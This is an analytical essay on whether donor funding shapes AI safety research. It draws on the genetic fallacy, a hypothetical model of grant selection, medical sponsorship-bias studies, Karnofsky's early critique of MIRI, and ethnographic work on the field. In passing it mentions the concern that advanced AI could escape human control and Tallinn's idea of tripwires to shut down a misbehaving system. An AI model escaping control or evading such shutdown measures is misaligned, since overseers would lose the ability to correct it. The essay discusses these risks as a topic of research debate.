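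The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini reported that hostility to AI appeared to have grown since the attacks on effective altruism began, and that 63% of Americans polled by Politico thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The attacks may not have caused the change, since they began within days of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

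## Does the money steer the research? Testing the inference

Timnit Gebru and David Sacks both treated the source of the money as a reason to distrust what AI safety researchers say. The crudest form of this argument is a well-known fallacy, but a weaker form is legitimate.

### When a belief's origin matters

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief by where it came from while ignoring the evidence for it. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021) traces the term to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel and gives the example of opposing smoking bans today because Nazi Germany had one. This is a mistake because there is overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, and scientists would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed.

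In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) describes a hypothetical politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed she would lose her seat otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong, just as her courage wouldn't make it right if she had lost campaign contributions by taking it.

Klement thinks a belief's origin does sometimes count as evidence of whether it is true. If someone with good eyesight sees a cat on a mat from a few feet away in daylight, the cat is probably there, because people are rarely mistaken in those conditions. It is much harder to use a belief's origin to show that it is false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. Learning that a belief came from an eight-ball removes a reason to trust it but gives no reason to believe the opposite. Only an "anti-reliable"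 source, one that is wrong more often than right, would give such a reason.

Suppose a critic proved that a researcher warned about AI only because a donor paid her to. Her warning would lose its value as evidence, and her readers should return to the view they held before reading it. To conclude that AI is safe, the critic would have to show that warnings people are paid to give are usually false.

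The loss still matters to readers who depend on experts. Few people can judge whether a method of controlling AI works. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky compares this to taking advice from the chess computer Deep Blue. People can't check every position the program examined, but they trust its move because they understand how it searches. Someone who relies on experts likewise needs some idea of how the experts came to agree.

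According to Klement, this kind of trust rests on the reasoning that if many informed people believe something, and the best explanation is that the facts led them to it, then it is probably true. A critic can reply that there is a better explanation, for example that a donor chose those people because they already believed it. This reply is fair, even though it looks like the genetic fallacy, because the argument for trusting the experts was also about where their belief came from.

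### An invented field of 100 researchers

A donor can fund a group of researchers whose beliefs differ sharply from those of the whole field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 researchers study AI, and 30 of them believe that advanced AI could escape human control. A donor who shares this belief funds 27 of the 30 and 7 of the other 70. Of the 34 researchers the donor supports, 27, or 79%, hold the belief, compared with 30% of the field.

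Among all 100 researchers, the figure is still 30%. But a journalist who interviewed only grantees, or went to a conference for them, would find that about four in five were worried.

The balance of the whole field could shift later if researchers without grants moved to other work. Suppose two-thirds of the 66 people without grants leave, in the same proportion from each side, so that 1 believer and 21 doubters remain. The field now has 56 researchers, and 28 of them hold the belief. The donor has raised the believers' share from 30% to 50% without persuading anyone.

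In this example the donor is nine times as likely to fund a believer as a doubter, since 90% of believers get money and 10% of doubters do. That multiplies the odds by nine. The 30 to 70 in the whole field becomes 270 to 70 among the grantees, which is the same as 27 to 7. The effect depends on how common the belief was to begin with:

| Believers among 100 researchers | Believers funded | Doubters funded | Believers' share of grantees |
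|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 30 | 27 | 7 | 79% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |

The grantees' agreement therefore still carries some information. A reader who knew that the donor favoured believers nine to one could divide the odds of belief among grantees by nine to recover the whole field's opinion. Outsiders can't do this for AI safety without seeing the rejected proposals. The variety of awards in the 2015 call suggests that its judges were much less selective about belief than the imaginary donor.

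The example also assumes that believers and doubters are equally good at research. If the doubters had written worse proposals, a donor who cared only about quality might have picked the same 34 people. A lopsided result alone therefore doesn't show that the donor was choosing based on belief.

A reader who can check a proof or repeat an experiment doesn't need the percentages, but the grants may affect which proofs and experiments exist. The donor has paid 27 believers and only 7 doubters to work on the problem, so a careful reader may find more good arguments for the belief only because more people were looking for them.

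### Sponsors and results in medicine

Medical researchers have measured how sponsors affect results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* counts hundreds of such studies since the mid-1990s. A typical study takes the trials of a class of drugs and compares the outcomes of those the industry funded with the outcomes of the rest.

The main synthesis is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). It includes 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Two assessors screened the papers and extracted the data.

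| What company-sponsored studies did, compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Found favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Drew favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Had a low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Drew conclusions that agreed with their results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

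A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 other studies found a product worked, about 64 of 100 company-sponsored ones would. The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For harms it runs from well below 1 to almost 3, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether sponsorship made a difference. They rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for whether products worked and low for overall conclusions.

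The reviewers found no difference between company-sponsored and other trials in how they assigned patients to treatments, kept track of them or selected outcomes to report. Company trials were better at blinding, or keeping patients and researchers from knowing who got which treatment. Cochrane therefore concluded that the bias came from something standard checks miss. For example, a company could run a trial perfectly but test its drug against a weak alternative. If something similar happens in AI safety, competent work on a badly chosen question would also pass the usual checks.

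Even among trials with some industry money, the amount of company involvement seems to matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. But companies may be most willing to fund a trial entirely when they already expect the drug to work.

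Researchers without company money can also have biases. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The studies without industry sponsors found larger benefits. Company-sponsored authors still drew favourable conclusions more often, in 18 of 19 studies compared with 21 of 28 without industry sponsors, though the difference could be due to chance.

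### Why AI safety has no equivalent

A drug company wants its drug to work, but it's much less clear what an AI safety donor wants a study to find. If researchers show that a safety technique works, the donor may be pleased that the grant produced something useful, but the finding also weakens the case for alarm and therefore for more grants. So two people sorting the same papers into "favourable" and "unfavourable" might disagree about many of them.

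Medicine also has trials that are alike enough to pool, and most trial reports declare who funded the work. AI safety research includes proofs, experiments on models, forecasts and policy papers, and a lot of it appears in forum posts without peer review. Much of the research is closer to basic science than to clinical trials, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* points out that even in medicine, less is known about funding effects in basic science.

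Another problem has been finding a comparison group. When one funder supplied most of the money, as Open Philanthropy did before FTX, few similar projects had other sponsors. This may be changing. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post that tracks the field's money and research topics, reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, with new money from public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union.

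A modest study should now be possible. Researchers could collect papers that test the same kind of safety technique, hide the funders' names, and ask outside experts how strongly each paper's conclusions follow from its results. They could then compare the donor-funded papers with the government-funded ones. This would be better evidence than a list of billionaire donors, but the result would be hard to interpret if the governments had hired their advisers from the same community. The statin studies show why the comparison group shouldn't be assumed to be neutral.

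### Karnofsky's doubts before Open Philanthropy

Without such a study, the best evidence of causation is the order of events. The worry about losing control of machines long predates the donors. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in a 1960 essay, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, that the catastrophe of machines' dominance would come "nearer and nearer" as they became more efficient. Yudkowsky's group, then called the Singularity Institute and now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was working on the problem long before Musk or Open Philanthropy funded the field.

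Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, was worried about AI while he was still refusing to fund this work. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame many people laughed at the subject (GiveWell 2010). He also wrote that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. Nick Beckstead, who would run the FTX Future Fund 12 years later, commented on the post.

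The next year Karnofsky discussed the Institute with Jaan Tallinn, who supported it. GiveWell (2011) published the transcript, in which Tallinn said he hoped for research that would make AI development safer, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down a misbehaving system. Karnofsky compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed.

In May 2012 Karnofsky (2012) published a long review of the Institute on LessWrong. He had three main objections:

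1. The Institute wanted to design an AI with goals so carefully chosen that it would be safe to let it reshape the world. Karnofsky thought this would be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%.
2. The Institute ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the user, but doesn't drive the car. By concentrating on systems that act on their own, he thought, the Institute might be increasing the danger.
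3. Its predictions depended on many specific assumptions about how AI would develop. He thought there was a better than 90% chance that its distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

He also doubted that the organisation was competent. It had few impressive endorsements, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He recommended that donors who cared about existential risk put their money aside until they found something better.

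Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's head, read a draft and replied that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or ones the Institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

Karnofsky later changed his mind about funding the work, and by 2016 Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority. He recalled that year that most of the MIRI supporters he met had argued from a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and that for some time he had thought this was the main disagreement (Karnofsky, 2016).

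This history is good evidence that Open Philanthropy's money did not create the concern, since its future director was already concerned at least five years before Open Philanthropy funded the 2015 call. But the history does support the selection claim. Karnofsky did not recommend the Institute while he rejected its arguments, and hundreds of millions of dollars followed after he came to think AI safety was worth funding. He had explained his position publicly and in detail, so he was probably not simply looking for a cause that would benefit his friends.

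Karnofsky could find no statement in which Peter Thiel, one of the Institute's rich donors, agreed with its specific views. He thought Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general. If Karnofsky was right, a donor's opinions were a poor guide to the research he paid for.

### What Ahmed and her colleagues observed

The most detailed outside study of the field, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, began with the FTX Future Fund. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton started it in 2022 and published it in the journal First Monday in 2024. They call AI safety an "epistemic community", a group with its own shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

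The study is an ethnography of how a community behaves. It covers online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. A separate project, which Ahmed presented at Princeton CITP, examined how people who work on alignment do their jobs.

Ahmed and her colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who wants to discuss the ethics of AI. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides to work on AI risk. She then takes a job at a company that builds large language models. No one in the story pays her to change her mind, but if donors helped fund the group or the forums, they influenced her by making some ideas much easier to find than others.

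Recruitment like this has greatly changed who works in the field. *Building the field of AI safety*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the number of people working full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. It attributes much of the growth to organised recruitment and training, though its purpose is to encourage more of both. Most people now in the field therefore joined after the large grants began. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had each reached the same view separately.

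Ahmed made a stronger claim about money in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the Overthink podcast. She said the field wouldn't have got so much public attention without hundreds of millions of dollars from its philanthropies. She may well be right, but the study can't establish it, because Ahmed and her colleagues had no similar field without donors to compare it with. She also mentioned that people do a lot of the work unpaid, which suggests that money isn't the only thing holding the community together.

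She explained that the team had found out who worked on AI safety partly by looking at whom the Future Fund supported. That was sensible, but anyone who starts from a donor's grantees will mostly meet people the donor liked, as the journalist did in the invented example. The forums and research papers would have corrected some of this bias.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) repeats the study's warning about "monoculture", the risk that a close community relying on trust and reputation will stop noticing its own mistakes. It proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to share their materials and let others verify their results. This would also help with the funding problem, because readers could check a claim without having to wonder how the donor chose its author.

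AI safety researchers have been slow to submit to such checks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own institutions, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is peer review, which is most useful when the reviewers don't depend on the same funder as the author.

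### The field after FTX

If FTX's money had been steering the research, the research should have changed direction when the money disappeared in November 2022. Ahmed and her colleagues wrote that the community was "still going strong" after the Future Fund dissolved. The Alignment Research Center returned its FTX money and carried on. *A genealogy of AI safety* calls 2024 a record year for new organizations in the field.

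The Future Fund's collapse is a weaker test than it looks. The fund had existed for nine months, so for many researchers its collapse only meant returning to the position they had been in the year before. Open Philanthropy remained, with similar priorities, and could support some of the people who had lost their grants. ChatGPT also appeared in the month of the collapse and drew in new researchers and money. The field's survival suggests that FTX wasn't essential to its agenda, but is little evidence of what would have happened if all the donors had left together.

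Looking at individual topics gives a slightly better test. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that the money and the research "almost never arrive together". Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as its grants of roughly $1 million would predict. In AI governance, the money came before the publications.

The interpretability figure counts against the idea that researchers simply go wherever donors pay. But companies such as Anthropic do much of this work themselves, and the $1 million wouldn't include their staff's salaries. FTX, Moskovitz and Tallinn all invested in Anthropic, so some of the same donors' money may have reached interpretability as investment rather than grants. The pattern in governance fits the selection claim, although donors could also have seen a need before academics did.

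Some people who never depended on these donors share the concern. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had been famous in his field for decades, so he didn't owe his career to AI safety grants. In autumn 2026 Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. thezvi cites this and other resignations as evidence that the warnings aren't marketing.

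Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that someone is sincere but, as with Klement's politician, not that they are right. It also doesn't prove that they reached their view independently, because a person who has never received a grant may have read books and forums that donors helped to promote. Hinton's opinion carries weight because of what he knows about neural networks, but Yann LeCun also knows a great deal about them and disagrees with him.

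### The critics' own funders

Large foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, paid to launch Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. Foundations like these care about inequality and discrimination, and naturally support researchers who do too. The arithmetic of the 100 researchers also applies to them. If most people at AI ethics institutes think present harms matter more than superintelligence, some of that agreement may reflect whom the foundations chose to fund.

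Others can check their findings in the same way. In the podcast, Ahmed mentioned face recognition systems that misidentify people and lead to wrongful arrests. Anyone with the system and a set of photographs can measure how often it errs, and the result doesn't depend on who funds the tester.

Ahmed once held a position at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society and is on the ethics side of the dispute. Her study appeared in a special issue of First Monday, alongside Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, reports that both editors of the issue, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, worked with the research institute Data & Society. The editors wrote that what people could say in mainstream computer science seemed "constrained by the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists". A defender of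 AI safety could point out that these scholars also form a small network with shared views. That would be a reason to read the study carefully, but it wouldn't make its description of the forums or prizes inaccurate.

The editors' complaint about industry is closer to the medical evidence. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare technology companies' funding of academic research with the tobacco industry's. They argue that companies can influence both individual scientists and whole universities, which matters because governments rely on academics for advice about AI. A company that sells AI products has a direct interest in that advice, much as a manufacturer has in a trial of its drug. It is therefore easier to argue that there is a conflict of interest in company funding than in most foundation funding, though Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic makes the distinction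 less clear.

Their comparison shows that the technology and tobacco industries used similar methods, but not that technology money has distorted research as much as tobacco money did. Showing that would take something like Cochrane's comparison of results.

A dispute at Harvard shows how hard it is to prove influence in a single case. Joan Donovan, who studied misinformation there, was working on documents that a whistleblower had leaked from Facebook. She lost her position after Mark Zuckerberg's charity gave the university $500 million, and she accused officials of giving in to his company, Meta. Harvard denies this, according to Marketplace's *Is Big Tech using philanthropy to influence universities?* (2024). The order of events fits her account, but Harvard could also have ended her project for its own reasons. To settle the question, an outsider would need to know what the officials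 discussed when they decided.

Critics of AI safety can also make their case without evidence of this kind. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the literature for unstated assumptions behind the claim that AI threatens human existence. If one of those assumptions is false, any argument that depends on it fails, regardless of who funded the research.
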